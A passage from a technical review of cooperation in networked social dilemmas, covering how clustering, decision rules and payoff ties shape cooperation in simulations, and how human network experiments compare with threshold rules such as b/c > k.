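Between 8/5 and 5/3 on the lattice, however, runs ended with an average of 65 clusters that were still changing and none that were stable. Segovia-Martin interprets them as clusters that had not finished growing. Szabó and Fáth describe a lasting balance in this range, in which cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors invade elsewhere, and the average share of cooperators rarely depends on the starting arrangement. After 100 steps, the share of cooperators had a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation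 of 0.14, which suggests that many runs had not yet reached this balance and that 0.21 may not be the long-run level. Roca and colleagues ran populations of the same size for 10,000 steps and averaged over the last 1,000.

### Triangles and longer loops

The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same player are linked to each other, forming a triangle. On the lattice, a player's eight neighbours form 28 pairs, of which 12 are linked, so the coefficient is 3/7. The whole lattice has 40,000 triangles. A random regular network of the same size and degree has about 57 triangles on average, and its coefficient is below 0.001.

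Roca and colleagues found differences between lattices and random networks at degrees 6 and 8, which they attribute to triangles. The lattices have clustering coefficients of 2/5 and 3/7 at those degrees, whereas the square lattice of degree 4 has no triangles and behaved much like a random network. They also reshuffled links on the lattices with a probability of 1%, keeping every degree the same. This created shortcuts but left most triangles intact, and the final levels of cooperation barely changed under any of the four copying rules they tried.

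Triangles can also affect cooperation when degrees are unequal. *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (2008) compared six scale-free networks with the same degree distribution, no degree correlation and clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.65, and found that cooperation increased with clustering.

More triangles do not always increase cooperation, though. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman rewired lattices and rings of degree 4, 6 and 8 to vary their clustering coefficients. The steps in cooperation stayed at the same payoff values and only their heights changed, but not always upward as clustering increased. Rewired rings had less cooperation than rewired lattices with the same degree and clustering coefficient, except when clustering was very low. Rewiring a few links on a ring reduced cooperation abruptly, because a cluster of cooperators on a ring can expand in only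 two directions and a few rewired links at each end can stop it.

Manshadi and Saberi (2011), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Graphs with Large Girth*, reached the opposite conclusion about short loops. In their model, cooperation was more likely to emerge on networks without short loops. Defection spread faster on networks with many loops of three or four players, where defectors could surround cooperators and benefit from several of them at once.

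Loops longer than triangles can also hinder cooperation. Vukov and colleagues compared the kagome lattice with a network of randomly connected triangles. In both, every node has degree 4 and the clustering coefficient is 1/3, but the random triangle network has few longer loops. Cooperators survived at a higher temptation to defect on that network. When two growing branches of cooperators meet around a loop, the defector between them has cooperating neighbours on both sides and earns enough to block them. Above a noise level of about θ = 0.4, triangles no longer helped, and a random network with almost no short loops of any kind supported cooperation best.

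### Repeating the test by rewiring

The lattice and the random network differ in triangles, longer loops and the distances between players, so comparing only these two cannot separate their effects. One can make intermediate networks by repeatedly swapping the ends of two links, which preserves every degree. *A dynamic mechanism for prevalence of triangles in competitive networks* (2026) notes that each pair of links can be reconnected in two ways, and that repeated swaps can turn a network into any other with the same degrees. Clustering rises if one accepts mainly the swaps that create triangles, and falls if one favors those that destroy them.

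*Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) used rewiring of this kind to vary clustering, starting from rings in networks of 30 players. For a test of Segovia-Martin's results, the lattice is a better starting point, because rings respond so strongly to the first few swaps. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Rewire the lattice until its clustering coefficient falls to about 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and make several networks at each level. Segovia-Martin used one random network for all runs, so the published spread doesn't include differences between networks.
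2. Reject any swap that would link a player to itself, duplicate a link or split the network.
3. Simulate one temptation in each of the 11 intervals between candidates, such as 1.07, 1.155, 1.18, 1.225, 1.29, 1.37, 1.45, 1.55, 1.63, 1.71 and 1.85. This covers the two intervals that Segovia-Martin missed and avoids ties, with 11 values instead of 24.
4. Use the same starting arrangements for every temptation and every network.
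5. Run each simulation until nothing changes or the same sequence of states repeats. If neither happens, check that the average stays level when the run is twice as long.

All these networks have the same candidate values, so every fall in cooperation should still occur at one of those values. As triangles disappear, the first large fall should move in jumps from 8/5 to 8/7. It might stop on the way at 4/3, where a defector with six cooperating neighbours ties with a cooperator who has eight.

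One can also separate the effect of triangles from that of longer loops by adding triangles to the random network until its clustering coefficient matches that of a partly rewired lattice. If the level of cooperation differs between the two networks, the degrees and the clustering coefficient together are not enough to predict it.

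## Deriving the condition again for other games and decision rules

All the candidate lists so far come from two-player games in which players copy neighbours who earn more. If players decide in some other way, or play in larger groups, those lists no longer apply. One can derive a new list in three steps:

1. Write down the comparison that makes a player change strategy.
2. Set its two sides equal and solve for the payoff that varies.
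3. List the neighbour counts that can occur when a player makes this comparison, and work out the solution for each.

For pairwise comparison, these steps reproduce the static condition for a linked cooperator and defector. Four models from 2025 and 2026 use other comparisons or another game, and their conditions depend on different degrees.

| Decision rule | What the player compares | Degrees that matter |
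| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | its own payoff and a neighbour's | both players' |
| Aspiration | its own payoff and a fixed target | its own |
| Best response | what each option would earn it | its own |
| Joint decision | two players' payoffs before and after both switch | the larger of the two |
| Imitation in overlapping groups | its own payoff and a neighbour's | both players' and all their neighbours' |

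The argument that nothing changes between two candidate payoff values still holds if there is no noise and decisions depend only on which side of the comparison is larger. A tie still has no effect if no player ever faces it. But cooperation can now return after the last cooperator has gone, because players who don't copy can adopt a strategy that nobody around them uses.

### Comparing one's own payoff with a target

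In the model in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), each player compares its average payoff per neighbour with a target, called the aspiration, and ignores what its neighbours earn. The aspiration is the same for everyone. Without noise, a player switches strategy if its average payoff is below the aspiration and otherwise keeps its strategy. The model was motivated partly by experiments in which people did not seem to copy higher earners. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) calls this kind of rule "purely intrinsic" because the chance of switching depends on the player's own payoff.

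Let A be the aspiration. A cooperator of degree k with m cooperating neighbours exactly reaches it when

A = [mR + (k − m)S] / k

and a defector of degree k with n cooperating neighbours does so when

A = [nT + (k − n)P] / k

Each equation describes one player, so it does not depend on the neighbours' degrees. Rewiring a network without changing any player's degree therefore does not change the list. Both m and n range from 0 to k, because a player can be dissatisfied even if all its neighbours behave as it does.

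Aguilar-Janita and colleagues vary A in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, which is the donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Ties then occur at A = −1/2 + 3m/(2k) for cooperators and A = 3n/(2k) for defectors. For degree 4, these formulas give ten values of A.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator's tie | Defector's tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
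| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

This list also gives the expected direction of change in cooperation, which the list for pairwise comparison does not. When A rises past a cooperator's tie, those cooperators become dissatisfied and defect, so cooperation should drop. Cooperation should rise when A passes a defector's tie. If the degree is a multiple of 3, some of the ties coincide and cooperation can rise or fall. For example, degree 3 has only five distinct values, and at three of them (0, 0.5 and 1) some cooperators and some defectors become dissatisfied together.

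The simulations used 500 players, mean degrees from 3 to 6, synchronous updating and a random start with half the players cooperating. On random regular networks, cooperation changed abruptly at the predicted aspirations. On Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks, the curves were irregular, which the researchers attribute to many small transitions blurring together. Even a network with only degrees 3 and 5 has 13 aspirations at which a transition could occur.

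One can also predict the size of the change at the lowest tie. Up to A = −0.5, everyone is satisfied, so nobody switches. Just above it, only cooperators with no cooperating neighbours switch. If a random half of the players cooperate and everyone has degree 4, these cooperators make up 1/2 × (1/2)⁴, or about 3%, of the population. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that this estimate agreed well with their simulations. Cooperation then stays level until A reaches −1/2 + 3/(2k), where k is the largest degree in the network, so a single hub of degree 50 shortens this plateau from 0.375 to 0.03 in width.

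They also state that every run with A below 0 settles after one round under synchronous updating, which is true on the plateau but not always above it. With degree 4 and A = −0.05, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied. A chain of cooperators surrounded by defectors therefore loses its two end players in the first round, the next two in the second, and so on until none are left.

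The timing of updates matters most at intermediate aspirations, where synchronous updating could produce much more cooperation than updating one at a time, even from a start with 10% cooperators. Suppose everyone has degree 4 and aspiration A = 0.05. A defector with no cooperating neighbours earns 0, so it switches. At a random start with 10% cooperators, 59% of all players are such defectors. If they all switch at once, many have other new cooperators as neighbours and are satisfied. If they update one at a time, the first to switch has no cooperating neighbours and earns −0.5, while the defectors around it now earn 0.375 and are satisfied, so they keep defecting.

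When A is above 1.5, no player can be satisfied, so under synchronous updating everyone switches every round. A population that starts with 10% cooperators therefore alternates between 10% and 90%. The average is one half, the same as when players update one at a time, but the list of ties does not show whether cooperation stays at one half or alternates in this way.

The ties also don't locate changes that noise causes. In a game where everyone is satisfied if all cooperate or all defect, scale-free networks with mean degree 4 stayed near whichever of these states they started in up to a noise level of about θ = 0.1, then moved to an even mixture. Networks with a higher mean degree stayed near their starting state at higher noise levels. An earlier version of the model, with a well-mixed population instead of a network, produced both gradual and abrupt transitions (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil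 and colleagues, 2023, *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*).

### Choosing the best reply when there is a private alternative

A player who uses best response picks the strategy that would earn the most against its neighbours' current behaviour. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, Takesue (2026) applies this rule to a Snowdrift game with a third option. In the story of the two drivers, this option would be a detour that gets a driver home but reduces the driver's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the other driver does.

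Clearing the road is worth b to each player and costs 2c in total, which two cooperators share. The private solution costs c_I, where c < c_I < 2c < b. The last column of the table gives the total for a player of degree k with n cooperating neighbours.

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against anyone else | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | b − c | b − 2c | kb − (2k − n)c |
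| Defect | b | 0 | nb |
| Private solution | b − c_I | b − c_I | k(b − c_I) |

All three totals belong to the same player, so the conditions depend on only one degree, k, and one neighbour count, n. Cooperating gives the same total as defecting when b = (2k − n)c/(k − n), and the same total as the private solution when c_I = (2k − n)c/k.

To turn this list into a prediction, one has to decide which n matters. If everyone uses the private solution, n is 0 and nobody gains by changing. A cooperator who appears by chance raises n to 1 for each of its neighbours. Takesue reasons that cooperation can take hold only if these neighbours then prefer to cooperate, which requires

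b > (2k − 1)c/(k − 1) and c_I > (2k − 1)c/k

On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, a player with one cooperating neighbour earns 2b − 3c by cooperating, b by defecting and 2b − 2c_I by choosing the private solution. Cooperating is therefore best if b > 3c and c_I > 3c/2. With c = 1, b = 3.1 and c_I = 1.6, the three payoffs are 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. If c_I falls to 1.4, the private solution earns 3.4 and becomes the best choice.

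| Degree | b must exceed | c_I must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3c | 1.5c |
| 4 | 2.33c | 1.75c |
| 8 | 2.14c | 1.875c |

Having few neighbours thus lets cooperators compete with a lower-cost private solution, but only if the benefit is larger.

Takesue tested these thresholds on 10,000 players who chose the best option except for a one-in-a-million chance of choosing at random. Cooperation jumped near the predicted c_I for degrees 2, 4 and 8 as long as b was above its threshold. The predicted thresholds for b were also accurate, and randomly rewiring up to 15% of the links changed neither set of thresholds.

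The heuristic fails in several cases, most of which one can trace to the choice of n = 1:

- **Large benefits.** With degree 4 and b above 3c, cooperating beats defecting even when n = 2. Pairs of cooperating neighbours can then sustain cooperation, and it sometimes survived at c_I below 7c/4.
- **Well-mixed populations.** When everyone is linked to everyone, the formulas require c_I to be above about 2c, which the game rules out. Cooperators appeared anyway. A random start gives each player thousands of cooperating neighbours, so a threshold for n = 1 has little relevance.
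- **Noise.** On the ring with b = 3.1, cooperation rose only gradually with c_I when players sometimes chose worse options. At the noise level Takesue used (θ = 0.05), a player facing totals of 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0 fails to cooperate about 13% of the time.

Other values of n explain a further transition, in which the private solution nearly disappears. On the square lattice with four neighbours each, a player keeps using the private solution only if all its neighbours defect. Each of those defectors may have three cooperators as its other neighbours, in which case it keeps defecting as long as 3b exceeds 4b − 5c. This condition stops holding at b = 5c, where the private solution vanished in the simulations. With eight neighbours the same argument gives 13c/5, which the simulations also matched. On the ring it gives 3c, but about a quarter of players still used the private solution at much higher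 benefits. When one of two adjacent cooperators on the ring switches to the private solution by chance, the other may be left with no cooperating neighbour and switch too.

The third option, the private solution, may be why degree matters so much in this model. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, found that with only two strategies, the network had little effect on best-response players except in coordination games on lattices. The private solution adds an element of coordination because it is a safe choice, like hunting hares in the Stag Hunt.

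### Two players deciding together

Players who each choose their own best reply never start to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026), linked players sometimes choose together. A pair switches if at least one player gains and neither loses.

Consider two linked defectors in the donation game. One of them has degree k and n cooperating neighbours, so it earns nb. If both switch, it has n + 1 cooperating neighbours but pays c to all k, which gives (n + 1)b − kc. Its gain is

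(n + 1)b − kc − nb = b − kc

The neighbour count cancels, so each player has one threshold instead of a list. Both must agree, so the player with more links sets the condition, b ≥ lc, where l is the larger degree. If the two have equal degrees and nobody else takes part in the decision, b must be strictly greater than lc, because at b = lc neither gains.

This condition looks like the rule b/c > k for death-birth replacement, but it comes from a pair's immediate gain, not from competition for an empty place. When degrees are unequal, the two rules also use different values for k. In a network with degrees 3 and 5, two linked players of degree 3 can agree to cooperate once b exceeds 3c, but any pair that includes a player of degree 5 needs b to exceed 5c. If players of degree 3 link only to players of degree 5, no pair will agree to cooperate when b is below 5c.

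Das Bairagya and colleagues also give a simpler condition that uses only the largest degree in the network, l_max. If b ≥ l_max × c, any two linked defectors can switch to cooperation without loss. This condition is sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. On a network whose largest degree is 50, it requires b ≥ 50c, even though two linked players of degree 2 would agree to cooperate when b is just above 2c.

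If the condition holds, new cooperators can appear, but it doesn't determine how many will remain, because each may later revise their choice alone and defect. Das Bairagya and colleagues simulated 100 players on a ring, half of them cooperating at the start, and let p be the probability that a revising player decides jointly with a neighbour. Each run lasted 10,000 revisions, and they averaged 500 runs for each combination of b and p. When p was below 1, cooperation died out for b up to 2c. Above 2c, it persisted for every p between 0 and 1.

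They then derived the long-run share of cooperators by tracking how often each kind of neighbouring pair occurs:

share of cooperators = [7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)] / [2(4p + 1)]

This gives 16% for p = 0.1, 50% for p = 0.5 and 73% for p = 0.9, and the simulations agreed closely at b = 3c. The benefit does not appear in the formula, so raising b further above 2c does not change these percentages. If players always decide jointly (p = 1), the population freezes into a mixture with no two adjacent defectors when b is above 2c. When b is below 2c, the mixture has no two adjacent cooperators, because two linked cooperators gain by defecting together.

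Larger coalitions can lower the threshold, but only if their members have several links to each other. A defector with degree k and d partners in the coalition gains db − kc when the whole coalition switches to cooperation. In a triangle of players with degree 4, each has two partners, so b need only exceed 2c, compared with 4c for a pair. Three players in a row on a ring have the same threshold as a pair, because those at the ends still have one partner each. Degrees alone therefore don't determine the threshold for coalitions of three or more.

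The researchers use their condition to explain why earlier simulations found that collaboration helped only on sparse networks. In those simulations, the payoffs were equivalent to a cooperator paying c′ and both players receiving b′, with b′ less than c′. The cooperator's net cost is c′ − b′, so the condition becomes b′ ≥ c′k/(k + 1) when every player has degree k. With degree 2, values of b′ in the top third of the range from 0 to c′ satisfy this condition, but with degree 9 only those in the top tenth do.

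All these thresholds assume that joint decisions are free and that both players keep their word. A cost of collaborating would raise the thresholds, and if a partner promised to cooperate and then defected, the gain would disappear.

### Public goods in overlapping groups

In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all group members share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. On a network, each player belongs to one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour, so a player of degree k takes part in k + 1 games.

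A neighbour's group also contains that neighbour's other neighbours, so the number of cooperating neighbours is no longer enough to calculate a player's payoff. The payoff also depends on what players two steps away do and on the neighbours' degrees, which determine how many players share each pool.

In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) work out some thresholds for a ring where each player has two neighbours on either side and each group has five members. Players use proportional imitation before conformity is added to the model.

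Take one defector among cooperators. Each of its five groups contains four cooperators and pays it 4r/5, so it earns 4r in total. Of the cooperators it can copy, the best paid are two places away on the ring. Three of their groups include the defector and two do not, so they earn 3 × 4r/5 + 2r − 5, or 22r/5 − 5. The two payoffs are equal when

4r = 22r/5 − 5

which gives r = 12.5. Below this value, the defector never copies a cooperator.

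That is much higher than the value at which the defector would gain by cooperating. Switching would earn it 5r − 5, which is more than 4r once r exceeds 5. When r is between 5 and 12.5, a player using best response would therefore cooperate, while one who imitates keeps defecting because every neighbour earns less than it does.

Defectors earn less when they stand next to each other, so the threshold falls as their group grows. Manfredi and colleagues calculate the threshold for rows of up to four defectors, and the same method works for longer rows.

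| Adjacent defectors | Outermost defector earns | Best cooperator it can copy earns | It can switch if r exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4r | 22r/5 − 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16r/5 | 4r − 5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 13r/5 | 19r/5 − 5 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 11r/5 | 19r/5 − 5 | 3.13 |
| 5 or more | 2r | 19r/5 − 5 | 2.78 |

The simulations used 1,000 players and whole-number values of r from 1 to 5. On the ring, cooperators died out at r = 2, where even a long row of defectors cannot shrink. Cooperation averaged 70% at r = 3 and about 98% at r = 4 and 5. It never reached 100%, which fits the first two rows of the table, where single defectors and pairs cannot disappear at any r up to 5. The tested values are too far apart to show whether cooperation changes at r = 2.78, 3.13 or 4.17.

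The thresholds also depend on the ring's regular overlaps. When the researchers rewired 5% of the links, average cooperation at r = 3 fell from 70% to 1%, although the mean degree was still 4.

### Adding conformity

Manfredi and colleagues then let players respond to what is common around them as well as to payoffs. Each player has a fixed weight α between 0 and 1. Its probability of copying the neighbour it has picked is

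α × (payoff term) + (1 − α) × (share of its neighbourhood that behaves like that neighbour)

where the neighbourhood includes the player itself. The second term contains no payoffs, so a tie no longer separates what can happen from what cannot. The lone defector on the ring sees four cooperators among five players. Even when r is far below 12.5, it copies a cooperator with probability (1 − α) × 4/5, which is 40% per round if α is 0.5.

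The table gives the average share of cooperators at the end of the runs. The average weight on payoffs was about 91% in populations with weak conformity, 50% with moderate conformity and 9% with strong conformity.

| Network | r | No conformity | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 3 | 70% | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Ring | 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewired ring | 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
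| Rewired ring | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Scale-free | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Scale-free | 3 | 70% | 68% | 33% | 43% |
| Scale-free | 4 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 49% |

On the ring, even weak conformity removed the last defectors at r = 4, as the calculation for the lone defector suggests. On scale-free networks, moderate or strong conformity lowered cooperation when r was 3 or 4. Conformity makes a cooperating hub more likely to copy a neighbour with a lower payoff, especially if most of its neighbours defect. Every run with conformity on these networks ended in full cooperation or full defection, so an average of 49% means that about half the runs reached full cooperation. Under strong conformity, the result depended only weakly on r, and the chance of full cooperation was still no higher than 54% at r = 5.

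## Testing degree-based thresholds with people

The researcher chooses the copying rule in a simulation, but only the network and the payoffs in an experiment with people. Participants respond however they like, so the experiment tests both a threshold and an assumption about human behaviour.

In most of these experiments, each participant occupies one position in a network and, in every round, either cooperates with all neighbours or defects against all of them. Participants then see each neighbour's choice and usually each neighbour's earnings. For comparison, researchers often shuffle everyone's position after each round, which keeps the number of neighbours the same but changes who they are.

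### A test on both sides of b/c > k

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues varied degree and benefit. They recruited 1,163 people online and placed them on rings, linking each person to the nearest one, two or three people on each side, for a degree of 2, 4 or 6. They combined these degrees with b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 to make nine treatments. Each treatment had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

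Three treatments satisfied the rule b/c > k: degree 2 with ratios of 4 and 6, and degree 4 with a ratio of 6. In these, cooperation fell at first and then held steady over the second half of the game. In the other six it kept falling, and by the last round it was significantly lower. Treatments with b/c equal to k ended with no more cooperation than those below the threshold.

Cooperation declined when Rand and colleagues repeated the three favourable treatments with new neighbours every round. In a separate 50-round laboratory experiment with 109 Yale students, degree 2 and b/c = 6, cooperation was stable with fixed neighbours and fell with shuffled ones. Clustering appears to explain the difference. Above the threshold, cooperators on fixed networks had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators did.

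The evidence for the exact position of the threshold is weaker. Only degree 4 had treatments on both sides of it; degree 2 had none below and degree 6 had none above. The treatments above the threshold therefore tended to have fewer neighbours and higher benefits. After controlling for b/c, Rand and colleagues still found more cooperation above the threshold in the last round, but the difference was only narrowly significant (P = 0.047).

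The thresholds also depend on group size. For 24 players, the exact weak-selection thresholds for degrees 2, 4 and 6 are 2.2, 5.5 and 11. Every treatment stays on the same side of its threshold, but at degree 4, b/c = 6 is only slightly above it and would not exceed it in a session of 20 people or fewer. Sessions ranged from 15 to 34 people.

People could also produce this threshold without copying anyone. Rand and colleagues point out that when b exceeds kc, the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so someone willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose overall would need only one such neighbour. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates players who learn from their own payoffs. In its simulations with degree 2, fixed neighbours raised cooperation at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2, as in the experiments.

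### Experiments in which the network made no difference

Several other experiments found no benefit from fixed neighbours. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid nothing. Cooperation began above 50% and fell to about 20% within about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% when the researchers shuffled the same students for 60 rounds, and returned to about that level when they fixed the positions again.

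In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) used the same payoff ratios with 1,229 high-school students. They placed 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with degrees from 2 to 16. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% in both networks, along nearly identical curves. In the second network, a participant's degree had no clear effect on how often they cooperated, although few participants had high degrees.

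These payoffs don't split into a benefit and a cost. To apply the threshold rule to them, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with

Q = (R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

which equals b/c in the donation game. For payoffs of 7 and 10, Q is 17/3, or 5.67. The rule therefore predicts that cooperation should fail with eight neighbours and succeed with four.

Simulations in which players copy their best neighbour predict the reverse. Scaled to R = 1, the temptation is 10/7, or about 1.43. With eight neighbours, this value lies between the ties at 7/5 and 3/2, where 88% of the players on Segovia-Martin's lattice cooperated. With four neighbours, it lies above 4/3, where Vainstein and Arenzon found low cooperation. People cooperated little on both lattices, so each prediction was right on only one of them.

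The result with four neighbours counts against the threshold rule, but Rand and colleagues note that it comes from only one lattice and one heterogeneous network. They also suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants would have. The prediction for the heterogeneous network also depends on which average is used. The network's mean degree was 3.13, but Konno's rule uses the mean neighbour degree, which is higher.

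Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose payoffs to satisfy the rule. Their 144 participants each played 50 rounds with four neighbours, in groups of 16 on 4 × 4 lattices, with b/c = 5. Cooperation still fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They conclude that the rule may need revision. But the exact threshold for 16 players of degree 4 is 7, so b/c = 5 was too low.

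The same correction applies to the experiment in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), where b/c was 3, too low even for a large population. The researchers divided 400 students into groups of 16 on the same kind of lattice, 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 with shuffled ones. Cooperation started at about 70% in both conditions and declined over 25 rounds, with no significant difference between them.

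Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, varied the arrangement of links while keeping every degree the same. Groups of 24 people, each with five neighbours, played a ten-round public goods game on one of five networks, which ranged from four separate, fully connected groups of six to a random regular network. Contributions fell in much the same way on all five. This result is consistent with a rule based only on degrees, which would predict no difference between these networks. The experiment did not test what happens when the degrees change.

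| Experiment | People per network | Degree | b/c or equivalent | Does b/c > k hold? | Outcome with fixed neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | no | declined, as when shuffled |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | no | about 20% cooperated |
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | no | contributions declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | yes | about 30% cooperated |
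| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 604 | 2 to 16, mean 3.13 | 5.67 | yes, using the mean | about 30% cooperated |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | yes, but not after correcting for group size | 30% to 40% cooperated |

Most of the null results thus lie where a threshold rule predicts failure. The large experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is the main exception.

### Whether people copy higher earners

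Traulsen and colleagues found some signs of copying in the students' choices. At first, 62% of decisions matched what a player who copies the best earner would do, and this share rose over time. Students were also more likely to switch when a neighbour who had chosen differently was further ahead in earnings.

But a match can arise by chance when there are only two options. In the 2010 experiment by Grujić and colleagues, more than 70% of choices matched copying the best neighbour. The researchers then reassigned the recorded sequences of choices to random positions on the lattice, which broke any real link between a person's choices and those of their neighbours. About the same share of choices still matched. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they had copied the best earner.

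Participants' choices depended more clearly on their neighbours' previous choices and their own. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, a person was more likely to cooperate again if more neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, the chance of cooperating was low and, if anything, fell slightly as more neighbours cooperated. Some of the 169 participants instead defected most or all of the time, 41 of them in the first stage and 69 in the last.

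Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. Participants could see what their neighbours earned per link, but the largest difference in earnings they saw did not predict their next choice. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) reanalysed three lattice experiments and found moody conditional cooperation in all three, but no significant evidence for pairwise comparison or for copying the best neighbour.

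People also respond to their neighbours' actions when they can't see what those neighbours earn. Suri and Watts hid neighbours' earnings and, in some sessions, had a computer control four of the 24 players. The human players contributed more when these four always gave everything and less when they always gave nothing. But people linked to two fully contributing computer players gave less than people linked to one, and the effect didn't reach players two links away.

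The best evidence for copying comes from Grujić and Lenaerts, who showed participants their neighbours' earnings in five sessions and hid them in four. In their fitted model, a ten-point larger difference in earnings multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.9 when participants could see it and by 1.3 when they couldn't. A correlation between earnings and switching is not enough to show copying, because even hidden earnings can predict switching if they are correlated with things people did see, such as how many neighbours defected. But the stronger correlation with visible earnings suggests that seeing them had some influence. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty because it treated every decision as independent, although the decisions came from only nine groups.

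Grujić and Lenaerts also caution that seeing a neighbour earn more may provoke an emotional reaction instead of deliberate copying. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* offers another explanation, that people weigh their own gain against the behaviour they see as normal in the group. It tests this 2016 model on data from the large Spanish experiment.

### Why payoff ties may not matter to people

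Moody conditional cooperation doesn't involve comparing earnings. If a person responds only to how many neighbours cooperated and to their own last choice, raising the temptation from just below the value where earnings tie to just above it doesn't change what they do. Payoffs may still affect how willing people are to cooperate in general, but the rule gives no reason to expect that effect to occur at particular values.

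This kind of behaviour can also make the network irrelevant. Suppose everyone cooperates with probability 0.1 plus 0.6 times the fraction of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. If everyone cooperates 25% of the time, that fraction averages 0.25, so the average probability of cooperating next is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 25%. Cooperation therefore stays at 25% on average, whatever the network's degrees. Mood complicates the calculation, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues cite an earlier model, based on people's behaviour in experiments, that predicted equal cooperation on both kinds of network.

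Even people who compare earnings may choose too inconsistently for the effects of payoff ties to be visible. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi function to their participants' choices, and their estimate corresponds to a noise level θ of about €0.83. The most anyone could earn in a round was €1.60. At that noise level, the chance of copying a neighbour is 53% if the neighbour earned €0.10 more and 87% if the neighbour earned €1.60 more. This much noise would turn each step into a gradual change spread over more than the whole range of possible payoffs.

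Participants also tried behaviours that none of their neighbours were using. In the same experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time. These switches break up clusters, so cooperation needs a larger benefit. Rand and colleagues found fewer of them under favourable conditions, where b/c exceeded k. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected only 5% of the time under those conditions, compared with 14% otherwise. At the 5% rate, the predicted thresholds for degrees 2 and 4 are 3.35 and 4.99, and b/c was above the relevant threshold in all three favourable treatments.

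Memory could shift the threshold in the other direction. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), players can base their choices on the previous round, and repetition lowers the threshold on networks where it is above 1 for a single round. Experiments with fixed neighbours are repeated games, so b/c = k may not be the right threshold for them. However, cooperation still declined among fixed neighbours in the unfavourable treatments of Rand and colleagues, so repetition alone was not enough to sustain it.

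### What a test of a candidate list would need

None of these experiments tests a candidate list. The study by Rand and colleagues comes closest, but with accumulated payoffs, b/c = k is also the value at which a cooperator ties with a defector who has one fewer cooperating neighbour. So if cooperation is higher when b/c exceeds k, we can't tell whether the average threshold or the tie is responsible. Rand and colleagues also tested some exact ties, such as b/c = 4 for degree 4, where cooperation may differ from the level on either side.

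A better test would use payoffs on both sides of several candidate thresholds, and two networks with different candidates. For example, one could run the donation game on random regular networks of 200 people, some with degree 3 and others with degree 4. Under both pairwise comparison and copying the best neighbour, the only candidate between b/c = 1.7 and b/c = 4.3 is 3 for degree 3, and the only candidates in that range for degree 4 are 2 and 4.

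| Ratios to compare | Can cooperation change, degree 3? | Can cooperation change, degree 4? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 and 2.3 | no | yes, at 2 |
| 2.7 and 3.3 | yes, at 3 | no |
| 3.7 and 4.3 | no | yes, at 4 |

Each network is a control for the other. If people simply cooperate more as the benefit rises, cooperation should increase across all three pairs on both networks. The average threshold predicts a change near 3 for degree 3 and near 4 for degree 4, so only the first pair can distinguish it from the list.

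The experiment would also need to:

- keep neighbours fixed, and include sessions with shuffled neighbours at the same payoffs
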